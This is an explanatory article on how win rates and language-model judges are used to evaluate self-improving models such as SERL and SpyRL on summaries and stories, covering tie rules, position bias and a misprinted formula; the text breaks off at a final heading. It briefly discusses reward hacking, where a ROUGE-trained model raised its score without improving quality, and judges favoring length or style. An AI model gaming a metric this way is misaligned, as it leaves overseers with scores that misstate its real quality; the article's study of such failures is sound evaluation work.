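# Win Rates and Language-Model Judges in the Evaluation of Self-Improving Models on Open-Ended Writing

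## What is a win rate, and why are open-ended outputs scored with one?

A win rate is the percentage of paired comparisons that a language model wins against a named opponent. Both models get the same prompts, and a judge reads each pair of outputs and picks the better one. Researchers usually score summaries, stories and general advice this way because these tasks have no answer key. Win rates are also the main evidence for self-improvement on such tasks, meaning training or revision in which a model supplies its own feedback, tasks or opponents.

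A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of writing, then usually train it further to imitate human-written answers. Neither stage directly trains the model for quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this training does not separate serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a slightly wrong synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating careless human writing as well as good writing.

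In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a whole answer, the answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the result or runs the code. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write such a checker as a function V(x, y), which returns 1 or 0 for a prompt x and an output y. They argue that this kind of training scales because V is unbiased, nearly free and available without limit. A summary or a story also has some level of quality, which they write as Q(x, y), but no program computes Q.

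### Tasks with many good answers

A task is open-ended when it has many acceptable outputs and nobody could list them all in advance. Stiennon and colleagues include a Reddit post that a 20-year-old man wrote shortly before his first date. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, and they plan to cycle to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips. His own summary of the post mentions three years in a relationship and describes him as terrified. One model's summary mentions the recent meeting but omits that this is a first date. Another model's summary includes the first date, the cycling and his nerves but omits how the two met. All three summaries are usable, and a reader choosing between them has to weigh one omission against another.

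Stories leave even more room for variation. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that describes a world where gamers live in districts according to the games they play, and asks for a continuation of about 200 words. One model wrote about two rebels who plan to sabotage a sentient server, and another wrote about a young woman who finds her captured brother in a derelict server farm. An answer key written beforehand would not contain either plot.

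### Why overlap with a reference text fails

The standard automatic way to score a summary was long to compare it with a human-written reference. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of such scores, which count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. One of these scores, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then compares the length of that series with the lengths of the texts, so that identical texts score 1 and texts with no words in common score 0.

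The beach post shows the problem. The poster's own summary has 21 words. It shares a series of ten words with the first model's summary, which omits the first date, but only eight with the second model's summary, which includes it. Part of the gap arises because the poster and the first model both wrote "going to the beach", while the second model wrote "cycling", which is more informative but doesn't count as a match. Human readers generally preferred the second model.

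Stiennon and colleagues measured the same thing across many pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from models trained only by imitation, ROUGE agreed with human readers about which was better roughly 57% of the time. For pairs from their better model, trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. They also tried selecting summaries by ROUGE, generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality as judged by people peaked early and at a much lower level than when they selected with a model trained on human preferences.

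Ou and colleagues later ran a harsher version of this test. As a baseline for SERL, their self-improvement method, they trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise ROUGE-L against the reference summaries in a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The baseline's summaries averaged 248 in length, against 1,190 for SERL's. (The unit is probably characters, since the training set-up capped outputs at 1,024 tokens.) OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the two models' summaries of 300 test articles. SERL won 295 comparisons, tied 5 and lost none, which gives it a win rate of 99.17% when each tie counts as half a win.

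Ou and colleagues attribute the result to either poor reference summaries or reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Independent evidence supports the first explanation, since Stiennon and colleagues found that their readers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary in the same dataset. Some of the margin may also come from a judge favoring longer text, because one set of summaries was nearly five times as long as the other. Even so, the model won none of its 300 comparisons, which indicates that it learned the wrong thing.

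### The definition

A win rate drops the reference text and asks only which of two outputs is better. The opponent is the baseline. The judge, in this field, is a language model that picks the better output, and a person who does the same job is a human rater. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, give the formal version. For a prompt x, the evaluated model m writes z_m and the baseline b writes z_b, and then

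win rate(m, b) = 100 × the average over prompts of f(z_m, z_b, x),

where f is the judge's verdict: 1 if it prefers the model's output, 0 if it prefers the baseline's. Some benchmarks use the judge's probability of preferring the model instead of a flat 1 or 0, and rules differ on ties and on the order in which the judge sees the two texts.

A win rate lies between 0% and 100%. Swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%, so 50% means parity. A win rate doesn't measure absolute quality. A model that wins 60% of comparisons may have written good stories, or bad stories that were usually slightly better than the other model's.

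Judges can also grade one output at a time, say out of ten. Ou and colleagues chose comparison because they consider "is A better than B?" an easier and more reliable question than "how good is A?", for both people and models. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline avoids this, because each new model needs only one set of comparisons, but every result then depends on the choice of baseline.

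### From human raters to automatic judges, 2020 to 2025

The models in this history are long out of date, but the procedures are still used. Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hired human raters to read a Reddit post with two summaries and pick the better one. The baseline was the summary written by the post's author. Raters preferred summaries from a fairly small model trained on such comparisons to the baseline 61% of the time. They preferred those from an imitation-trained model ten times its size 43% of the time. The training comparisons alone took raters thousands of hours.

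Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed using a strong language model as the judge. They had noticed that users strongly preferred chat assistants to the raw models behind them, but conventional tests such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU could not effectively distinguish the two. So they built two sources of comparisons. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It gathered around 30,000 votes in a month. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another, at least on pairs where neither side called a tie. This gave other groups a reason to replace human raters with a model.

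AlpacaEval, also from 2023, turned the idea into a leaderboard. It has 805 fixed instructions, and its makers first meant it as a quick check during the development of Stanford's Alpaca model. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) notes that the second version changed the baseline from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Dubois and colleagues then added a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both outputs were equally long. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a work on training from preferences, still used AlpacaEval 2.0.

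Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity, domain knowledge and creativity, and kept 500. Judging one model against the fixed baseline cost about $20. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Arena*, automated question writing as well as judging. One model writes the questions, two others debate the answers, and a committee of five models decides who won.

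These benchmarks include few writing tasks. Arena-Hard's filter left mostly technical problem-solving, and MT-Bench has only ten writing questions. Studies of self-improvement on writing therefore tend to build their own tests and also report AlpacaEval results. Ou and colleagues, for example, built theirs from 300 news articles and 300 story prompts.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

In self-play, copies of a model take different roles or compete, and the outcome of the game determines the reward. SpyRL, the method of Wang and colleagues, is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?*. Every player receives the same article, except that one player, the spy, gets a version with passages masked out. All of them write a summary, then read one another's summaries and vote on who the spy is. The program running the game assigned the roles, so it can check whether each vote is correct. Players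 receive a higher reward for their writing when they get fewer votes, and a summary that shows signs of missing information tends to get more. SpyRL therefore uses the votes as a proxy for the quality of a summary, which can't be checked directly.

In self-rewarding, a model judges its own outputs and trains on those judgements. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write four responses to each prompt and grade each from 0 to 5. They then used the best and worst responses in a training step called direct preference optimisation, which made the model more likely to produce text like the best and less likely to produce text like the worst. The new model repeated the cycle as both writer and judge. SERL is also a self-rewarding method, but it compares responses in pairs and also trains the model to judge consistently. Theoretical work often replaces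 the model's judgements with a simpler reward. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, so training reinforces responses that the model already considers likely.

In self-refinement, a model criticises its own output and rewrites it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. The feedback had to name a concrete change and the phrase it applied to. The loop ran up to four times, with earlier drafts and comments kept in the model's context. The method doesn't change the model itself, so *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies it as a way of using more computation when answering. Developers can also use the rewritten outputs as training data.

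### Why these methods depend on win rates

Researchers who improve a model at mathematics can report the share of problems it solves. Wang and colleagues do this for the mathematical part of their work but use win rates for summaries and stories. They have little choice, because there is no automatic checker for these outputs, which also rules out an ordinary reward during training. Human raters could judge them, but they are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants a score every few training steps.

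The opponent is usually the model before any self-improvement. Madaan and colleagues compared each model with the same model without the refinement loop. Yuan and colleagues compared the model from each round of training with those from earlier rounds and with a version trained only on human-written examples. Ou and colleagues used the unmodified Qwen3-8B. Because both sides have the same size and original training, a win rate above or below 50% suggests that the method made the difference. But the test is undemanding, because a model can beat its earlier version by a wide margin and still write badly.

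SERL also uses a kind of win rate as its training reward. The model writes four responses to a prompt, compares them in pairs, and rewards each response according to how many comparisons it wins. Qwen3-8B is the judge during training and GPT-4o is the judge in the final evaluation, so the final score tests whether GPT-4o prefers the same kinds of responses as Qwen3-8B.

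## How is a win rate computed?

To compute a win rate, researchers choose prompts, collect one output per model for each prompt, ask a judge to compare the two outputs, ask again with their positions swapped, combine the two verdicts, and average over the prompts. The first four steps vary little, but the rules for combining and averaging vary more, and different rules can produce win rates from 26% to 95% on one real set of verdicts.

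### One evaluation from start to finish

In a typical test, Ou and colleagues had SERL and its opponent each summarize 300 news articles once. Each prompt was an article followed by a one-line request for a summary. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a second run would produce different summaries and could change some of the winners.

GPT-4o then received the article, the two summaries (labelled Submission 1 and Submission 2) and four criteria: factuality, conciseness, objectivity and helpfulness. It was told to explain its reasoning step by step, to ignore the order and length of the submissions, and to finish with a 1 or a 2 in a fixed, machine-readable format. It could not call a tie. For stories, Ou and colleagues used five criteria adapted from a creative-writing rubric in an Australian literacy journal: plot, language, character and setting, originality, and presentation.

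One published example compares two summaries of a report on a 0–0 draw between Arsenal and Chelsea, one by SERL and one by Meta-Rewarding, another self-rewarding method. GPT-4o assessed each summary against the criteria, rated both accurate and neutral, and chose SERL's because it was slightly more concise. It also credited SERL's summary for mentioning Arsenal's need for summer transfers, but the article refers only to "work to do in the summer", so SERL's summary added the transfers.

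Telling a judge to ignore the order of the summaries doesn't make it do so, and a later section covers how strong this position bias is. Ou and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o about every pair twice, swapping the summaries' positions the second time. If it chose the same summary both times, the model that wrote it won that article. If it chose the same position both times, it had contradicted itself, and they recorded a tie. A tie in this kind of evaluation therefore means that the judge was inconsistent, though it may have strongly favored one summary each time.

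The 300 articles thus produce 600 verdicts and 300 results, and each result is a win, a tie or a loss. The win rate is the average of these results, counting a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as a value the researchers choose. Every article has the same weight, no matter how close the contest was.

### Prompt sets and their baselines

Some prompt sets come with fixed baseline answers, so every model is compared with the same ones. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, which Dubois and colleagues describe as representative of what people asked Stanford's Alpaca demo. It stores GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them, so a developer only has to generate the new model's answers. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and a full run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

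The original Arena-Hard uses GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, as its baseline. According to EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, the judge compares the model's answer with the baseline's twice for each prompt, once in each order. The second version suits research on writing better because it includes creative-writing prompts. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 250 of these and 500 new hard prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. OpenAI's o3-mini scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, which suggests that it is the baseline, at least for the hard prompts.

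Other sets supply prompts but no opponent, so researchers choose one themselves, usually the starting model. These sets include the CNN and Daily Mail collection; GovReport, which consists of long government reports; WritingPrompts, which pairs short story ideas with stories that people wrote from them; and WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

The difference matters when one study reports both kinds of score. Ou and colleagues report that SERL wins 62.83% of comparisons on news summaries and 69.88% on AlpacaEval 2. The opponent on the summaries was Qwen3-8B, SERL's starting model, so a score of 50% would have meant no improvement. On AlpacaEval 2 the opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, and Qwen3-8B already scored 55.07% against it before SERL training, so the gain there is about 15 points rather than the 20 implied by a 50% baseline.

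A reported win rate may also be an average over several prompt sets. Wang and colleagues tested SpyRL's summaries on GovReport and four other collections, and the 75.4% they report for the larger of their two models is the mean of five win rates. For stories, they had GPT-4o judge each pair on novelty, emotion, coherence and consistency as well as overall, giving five win rates per prompt set. The overall win rate comes from a separate judgment, not from averaging the other four. On WritingPrompts, the smaller model's four specific win rates average 75.9%, but its overall win rate is 81.3%.

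### Verdicts finer than win or lose

A judge that must answer 1 or 2 gives the same verdict for a narrow preference as for a strong one. AlpacaEval 2 avoids this by using the judge's probabilities. Before the judge generates the single token that names the better output, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and AlpacaEval 2 records the probability of the answer that favors the evaluated model. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions.

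Averaging a judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts can reverse a result. Suppose a judge gives a model a 0.55 probability of winning on each of three prompts and 0.05 on a fourth. Counted as hard verdicts, that is three wins out of four, or 75%. AlpacaEval 2 would average the probabilities and give the model 42.5%, because the one heavy loss outweighs the three narrow wins.

This method counts near-ties as roughly half a win, so it needs no separate rule for them. The one exception is two identical outputs, for which each side gets exactly half. A baseline scored against its own stored answers therefore gets 50% automatically, so its entry on the leaderboard of AlpacaEval's first version (50.0, with a standard error of 0.0) provides no information about the judge.

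AlpacaEval also differs in showing each pair to the judge only once, in a random order. Suppose a judge always chose whichever output came first. With random order, the evaluated model would be first about half the time and would score close to 50%. With an order swap, every pair would end in a tie, and the score would be 50% if ties counted as half. Both procedures would give about the same score, but only the order swap, which requires twice as many calls, would show that the judge is useless.

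Arena-Hard uses both an order swap and graded verdicts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* describes judgments on five levels and lists scores for single prompts from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. Scoring the five levels as 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 and averaging the scores from the two orders would give those steps.

### What to do with ties

Suppose models A and B both answer 300 prompts. The judge prefers A in both orders on 120 prompts and B in both orders on 75. On the other 105 its two verdicts conflict. There are three common ways to turn these counts into a win rate for A:

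- Give half credit for each tie: (120 + 52.5) / 300 = 57.5%.
- Drop the ties: 120 / 195 = 61.5%.
- Count only clear wins: 120 / 300 = 40%.

By the last rule A appears to have lost, although it beat B on 45 more prompts than B beat it.

Whether ties get half credit or are dropped, the two models' rates sum to 100% and a model scores 50% against itself. Neither is true if ties stay in the total but earn no credit. A would then score 40% and B 25%, which sum to 65%, and a model compared with itself would score below 50% if there were any ties. This figure can still be useful as the share of prompts on which a model clearly won, but 50% no longer means the models are equal.

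Half credit and dropping ties always agree on who is ahead. They differ in how far ahead the leader seems to be. With W wins, L losses and N prompts,

half credit = 50% + 50% × (W − L) / N

ties dropped = 50% + 50% × (W − L) / (W + L).

The only difference is the denominator. Dropping ties therefore moves the score further from 50%, and the effect grows with the number of ties. The effect is modest in the example because the judge was consistent on 195 of the 300 prompts.

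The gap between the two rules is much larger in SERL's story results. After 24 training steps, SERL had 51 wins, 243 ties and 6 losses against its starting model. Half credit gives 57.5%, the same as Model A's score in the example, while dropping the ties gives 89.5%. The two half-credit scores match for quite different reasons. The judge usually had a stable preference between A and B, and fairly often favored B. It rarely had a stable preference between SERL and the starting model, but when it did, it nearly always favored SERL. Reporting the numbers of wins, ties and losses shows this difference and lets readers apply any rule.

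Half credit is probably the best default, because it uses every prompt and keeps 50% as parity. But it pulls a score toward 50% whenever the judge is inconsistent, so an unreliable judge can make a real difference look small.

### The misprint in SERL's formula

Ou and colleagues define their win rate with a formula that matches none of these rules. With W wins, T ties and L losses, they print

win rate = (2W + T) / (2W + T + 2L).

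The numerator counts two points for a win and one for a tie, so a tie is worth half a win. The denominator should therefore be the total points available, two per prompt, or 2W + 2T + 2L. The printed formula has T where it should have 2T.

The printed formula gives model A a win rate of 345 / 495, or 69.7%, and model B a win rate of 255 / 495, or 51.5%. Both models appear to win more than half the time, and their rates sum to 121.2%. If every comparison ended in a tie, both would score 100%.

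The table shows the four calculations for the example and for the final SERL model's story results against Qwen3-8B, which were 78 wins, 213 ties and 9 losses.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Sum | SERL's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit for ties | 57.5% | 42.5% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Ties dropped | 61.5% | 38.5% | 100% | 89.7% |
| Clear wins only | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65% | 26.0% |
| Formula as printed for SERL | 69.7% | 51.5% | 121.2% | 95.3% |

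Ou and colleagues report 61.50% for these stories, so they evidently used half credit. For summaries, SERL had 120 wins, 137 ties and 43 losses against Qwen3-8B, which gives 62.83% with half credit and 81.4% by the printed formula. They report 62.83%. All the other counts in their appendix also fit half credit. The error is in the formula, not the results, but anyone who copied the formula into a new evaluation would get inflated scores.

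The AAAI-26 proceedings version does not correct the formula. It also omits the appendix with the counts and refers readers to the longer version. A careful reader could still notice the problem, because Ou and colleagues list the gap between the two models' win rates beside each result. Against one rival method, SERL's win rate is 55.17% and the gap is 10.33 points, so the rival's win rate is about 44.8%. The two rates sum to 100%, which the printed formula allows only if there were no ties.

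A few rows add up to only 298 or 299 comparisons, perhaps because a program couldn't read the judge's answer in the missing cases, but Ou and colleagues still divided by 300. This counts each missing comparison as a loss for SERL. Against R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a much larger open model, SERL's summaries had 156 wins, 114 ties and 28 losses. The paper reports a win rate of 71.00%, while dividing by the actual total of 298 would give 71.48%. The difference is less than half a percentage point in every row.

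### SpyRL's rule for combining verdicts

Wang and colleagues also have GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders, but their judge can declare a tie in a single comparison. A model wins a prompt if the judge picks it in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. If the judge picks a different model in each order, the result is a tie.

SpyRL calls this aggregation conservative, but it is more lenient than SERL's, which requires the same winner in both orders. If the judge prefers one response in one order and calls a tie in the other, SpyRL records a win and SERL would record a tie. Suppose the judge in the 300-prompt example could call ties, and that on 30 of the 105 undecided prompts it preferred A once and called a tie once, and on 10 it did the same for B. Under SERL's rule, the counts would not change, and A would still have a win rate of 57.5% with half credit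 for ties. Under SpyRL's rule, A would have 150 wins and B 85, with 65 ties, and A's win rate would be 60.8%.

Wang and colleagues don't state how the remaining ties enter the percentage. When they describe a second round of judging, which used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, they define the reported value as the proportion of comparisons in which the judge prefers the evaluated model. Taken literally, this definition counts only clear wins, but their parity check makes that reading unlikely.

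### A model scored against itself

For the parity check, Wang and colleagues ran each untrained model against itself under the same procedure. The two sides presumably had separate outputs for each prompt, because two identical texts should tie. Neither side should have an advantage, so the score should be close to 50%. If only clear wins counted, ties would lower the score. For example, with ties on a fifth of the prompts, the expected score would be 40%.

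The parity scores are slightly above 50%. The main tables of comparisons with the untrained models contain 60 of them, with a mean of 51.9% and a range of 50.0% to 53.8%. These scores cover two model sizes, five collections of texts to summarize, two sets of writing prompts and both judges. The average is about 51.5% with GPT-4o as judge and 52.4% with Gemini. A separate experiment on scientific articles and legislation has three more parity scores of 51.2%, 52.8% and 54.8%.

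Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. The 60 scores are not independent, since the five verdicts on each writing set concern the same pairs of stories, and both judges may have read the same texts. But even if the 60 scores are reduced to 14 combinations of model and prompt set, all 14 average above 50%. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, that would happen about once in 16,000 attempts. (How much a single win rate can vary by chance is the subject of a later section.)

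Wang and colleagues interpret the check differently. They describe the untrained models as scoring close to chance, and conclude that the order swap removed most of the position bias and that larger departures from 50% reflect real differences in quality. The first conclusion is true, but the check does little to support it. Each side appears once in each position, so a judge that always chose the first text would produce only ties, and the scores would stay near 50% however biased the judge was. The check can detect any other difference in how the evaluation treats the two sides, and it seems to have found a small one.

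There are several possible causes:

- The two sides' outputs may have come from slightly different settings. If one batch had a different length limit or amount of randomness, for instance, the judge would be comparing two slightly different writers.
- The scoring program may give ties more than half credit. SERL's printed formula would produce a parity score of 52% if about 8% of comparisons were ties.
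- The program may handle unreadable verdicts in a way that favors the evaluated model.

Wang and colleagues could separate some of these explanations by computing the other side's win rate from the same verdicts. If it came to about 48%, either the judge preferred one batch of outputs or the program was assigning verdicts to one side. If it also came to about 52%, the rule for ties would be at fault.

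An offset of two points hardly affects SpyRL's results, which are mostly above 70%, but it matters more for methods that score near 50%. R-Zero, a self-play method in which one copy of a model sets problems for another to solve, averaged 51.9% on summaries with the smaller model and 51.5% with the larger. The untrained models scored 51.7% and 51.8% against themselves, so R-Zero's training had no visible effect on the summaries, though both its scores would look like slight improvements if compared with 50%.

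## What win rates have self-improving models reported?

Researchers have reported win rates from slightly below 50% to a little over 80% for self-improving models against their own starting models on summaries and stories. Judges, baselines and prompt sets vary across studies, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

### The first self-rewarding methods

Yuan and colleagues' Self-Rewarding method rewards a model for good writing but not for good grading. Wu, Yuan and colleagues tried to fix that later in 2024 with Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgments and trains on the better ones.

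Ou and colleagues reran Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding on the newer Qwen3-8B to compare them with SERL. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and baseline, Qwen3-8B started with a length-controlled win rate of 52.37%. None of the three rounds of Self-Rewarding improved on that, and the best reached 51.29%. Meta-Rewarding peaked at 54.73% in the first of its four rounds and fell to 52.45% by the fourth.

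These figures may understate how well both methods work. To avoid using outside data, Ou and colleagues skipped the supervised training that normally comes first, part of which teaches the model how to grade.

### SERL

In SERL, the model's four responses to a prompt make six pairs. Qwen3-8B judges each pair four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 verdicts. Each response's reward is the share it wins of the 12 verdicts that involve it, with an adjustment for length that the next section covers.

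The model also earns rewards for its verdicts, which teach it to judge in line with its own majority opinion. The win shares rank the four responses, and a verdict scores +1 if it agrees with that ranking, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the two responses are tied. For example, if the responses win 10, 7, 4 and 3 of their 12 verdicts, a verdict for the first response over the second scores +1, and the reverse verdict scores −1.

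During training, the average judging reward rose from 0.45 to about 0.6. If tied pairs are ignored, this means the share of verdicts agreeing with the ranking rose from about 72% to 80%. The calculation uses no outside standard, so a model that always preferred the more ornate story would be perfectly consistent and receive the full reward.

SERL's judging reward seems to improve its writing. Ou and colleagues trained one version without that reward, and GPT-4o compared it with the full SERL model on 300 news articles and 300 story prompts. It had a win rate of 45.33% on summaries and 44.67% on stories. A version trained with only the judging reward scored 32.33% and 39.83%. The starting model scored 37.17% and 38.50% against SERL, so training on judging alone did not improve the writing overall.

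The table gives SERL's main results on the same prompts, with GPT-4o as judge and half credit for ties.

| SERL's opponent | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (starting model) | 62.83% | 61.50% |
| Self-Rewarding | 59.50% | 55.17% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 59.17% | 56.67% |
| Online-DPO | 55.17% | 50.50% |
| RLSC | 86.17% | no result |

For Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, Ou and colleagues used whichever round did best against SERL on each task, which favors those two methods. The choice of round matters a lot, since SERL's win rate on stories was 73.50% against the first round of Self-Rewarding and 55.17% against the third. SERL's win rate against the untrained model was only 61.50%, so the first round of Self-Rewarding probably made the stories worse.

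RLSC trains a model to make its likely responses even more likely. It had improved models at mathematics, but it lost heavily on summaries, and Ou and colleagues couldn't get it to train properly on stories. They suggest that narrowing a model's range of responses conflicts with the variety that open-ended tasks need.

Online-DPO is the most informative comparison because it is the method most similar to SERL. The model samples pairs of responses, picks the better one itself and trains on that choice, but it gets no reward for judging well. On 300 story prompts, SERL had 31 wins, 241 ties and 28 losses against Online-DPO, which is nearly even. This fits poorly with the test in which SERL did about five points worse without the judging reward. Most of SERL's gain on stories may come from comparing its own outputs in pairs, which both methods do.

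SERL's win rate against its starting model rose quickly during training. On stories, it was about even after 8 steps (49.83%) and reached 61.50% after 48. On summaries, it rose from 56.83% to 64.00% over the same steps. The 64.00% is slightly higher than the 62.83% in the main results, perhaps because Ou and colleagues used a different checkpoint or repeated the evaluation.

On AlpacaEval 2, again with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and baseline, SERL raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.37% to 59.90%. This 7.5-point gain is about half the 14.8-point gain in the ordinary win rate.

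### An untrained 8B model against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Ou and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the untrained Qwen3-8B with much stronger models. On the 300 story prompts, Qwen3-8B won 197 comparisons with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tied 94 and lost 9, a win rate of 81.33%. Its win rate against stories by GPT-4o itself was 63.50%. After SERL training, its win rate against Claude rose to 91.00%.

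A model with 8 billion parameters beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet at writing fiction four times out of five, which few people would expect. A preference for long stories doesn't explain the result, because Claude's were longer on average (1,632 against 1,369, probably in characters). A penalty for exceeding the requested 200 words doesn't explain it either, because SERL's stories were slightly longer than Claude's and did even better.

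GPT-4o may instead favor a style that Qwen3 models happen to write in. The story criteria include metaphor, symbolism and originality. In the one story comparison that Ou and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o praises SERL's imagery, citing "neon-lit grids" and "magic-infused walls". Many human readers would find such phrases overwritten. One example isn't enough to establish this, and Ou and colleagues had no human raters to check GPT-4o's preferences.

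GPT-4o can apparently tell a stronger writer from a weaker one when the two have similar styles. As expected, Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, with 105 wins, 192 ties and 3 losses on the same story prompts. When the models come from different families, differences in style may affect the verdicts more than differences in skill.

The results on the other tests were less lopsided. On news summaries, Qwen3-8B scored 48.33% against Claude, with GPT-4o as judge. On AlpacaEval 2, Claude's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 57.77%, ahead of Qwen3-8B's 52.37%.

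The 81.33% is therefore best read as a measure of GPT-4o's preferences in 200-word stories under these criteria, as is SERL's 61.50%, which comes from the same judge and criteria. Training may have made the stories better, or it may have strengthened traits that GPT-4o already favored in Qwen3-8B's writing.

### SpyRL

SpyRL's spy game has five players, all copies of one model. Four are civilians, who receive the full text. The fifth is the spy, whose text is missing one continuous passage (20% of the text for government reports). Players can vote on who the spy is or abstain.

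The voting reward is 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writing reward depends on the votes a player attracts, and Wang and colleagues define it for civilian j as

reward = (β / 4) × (s − c̄) − λ × (c_j − c̄),

where s is the number of votes for the spy, c_j is the number for civilian j, c̄ is the average for the four civilians, and β and λ are positive weights. The first term pays all the civilians when the group catches the spy. The second takes reward from civilians who look more suspicious than their fellows. The spy's reward is −β × (s − c̄), so the five writing rewards always sum to zero.

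For example, suppose both weights are 1 and the spy gets three votes, two civilians get one each, and the other two get none. The civilians average 0.5 votes. The spy's reward is −2.5, the two civilians with one vote get 0.125 each, and the two with none get 1.125 each.

The spy has a harder job, so the training program compares each player's reward with a running average for its role. A spy that does better than spies usually do gets credit even if the others catch it. Training also alternates between voting and writing, switching to writing once about 90% of votes are correct and back to voting once 40% are wrong.

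Wang and colleagues present this as a way of giving open-ended tasks a verifiable reward, but only the voting reward is fully verifiable, since the program knows who the spy is. The writing reward depends on how the other players vote, and they label it non-verifiable in a comment in their pseudocode. A vote for a civilian is always a mistake, yet it still lowers that civilian's reward, so only the pattern of mistaken votes separates a good civilian from a weak one.

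The voters also do much the same work as an ordinary judge. In the story game, they receive the original writing prompt and instructions to look for stories that are off-theme, shallow, badly constructed or unoriginal. Wang and colleagues write that the spy loses 20% of the story prompt, but the game instructions they print tell players that the spy has no prompt at all. If the spy has no prompt, voters could often catch it just by noticing a story on the wrong subject, and their votes would depend less on the quality of the writing.

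To show that votes track quality, Wang and colleagues ran 100 games on each task and had GPT-4o rank the five outputs from each game. Players with more votes had worse average ranks. But one of the five outputs is the spy's, which by design should be both worse and more suspicious, so the test would be more convincing with only the civilians' outputs.

The table shows SpyRL's win rates against the starting model of the same size. The summary figures are means over five collections, and the story figures are for overall quality.

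| Prompt set | Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o as judge | Qwen3-4B, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o as judge | Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73.9% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Stories, WritingPrompts | 81.3% | 81.8% | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| Stories, WritingBench | 75.1% | 81.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |

These large margins hold across different kinds of text. The summary models trained only on government reports, but the test collections also include news articles, meetings and chat conversations. With GPT-4o as judge, the win rate was at least 68.4% on every collection. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the smaller model on medical papers instead of government reports. Against the starting model, and again with GPT-4o as judge, this version won between 68.9% and 72.1% of comparisons on three collections of scientific articles and legislation.

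SpyRL's wins are unlikely to come just from a quirk of GPT-4o, since the second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was slightly more favorable to SpyRL than GPT-4o was in most cases. Both judges could still share a bias, such as one toward longer or more elaborate writing. Human raters also preferred SpyRL's stories, and SpyRL came close to a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric-based scores. Later sections cover both results.

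Wang and colleagues compared SpyRL with R-Zero and a similar self-play method, Absolute Zero. With GPT-4o as judge and the starting model as baseline, Absolute Zero averaged a win rate of 61.5% on summaries with the smaller model and 59.0% with the larger. On stories it scored between 54.0% and 58.1%. R-Zero had no visible effect on summaries and scored as low as 46.5% on stories. Both methods need problems with checkable answers, so they are weak comparisons for writing. Wang and colleagues didn't test SpyRL against SERL or any other self-rewarding method.

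They also tested each trained model on tasks it hadn't trained for. The version of Qwen3-4B that played the game with mathematical problems improved from 68.2% to 79.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But its writing got worse. GPT-4o preferred its stories to the starting model's 40.9% of the time, and its summaries between 41.7% and 45.6%. Gains on checkable problems therefore don't necessarily carry over to open-ended ones.

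Training on one kind of writing also improved results on the other, but by less than it first appears. The model trained on summaries scored 59.1% on stories. The model trained on stories scored between 51.8% and 56.1% on five summary collections, and Wang and colleagues count all five results as improvements. On the collection of Chinese meetings, however, it scored 51.8%, the same as the untrained model scored against itself.

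### Models that write their own tasks

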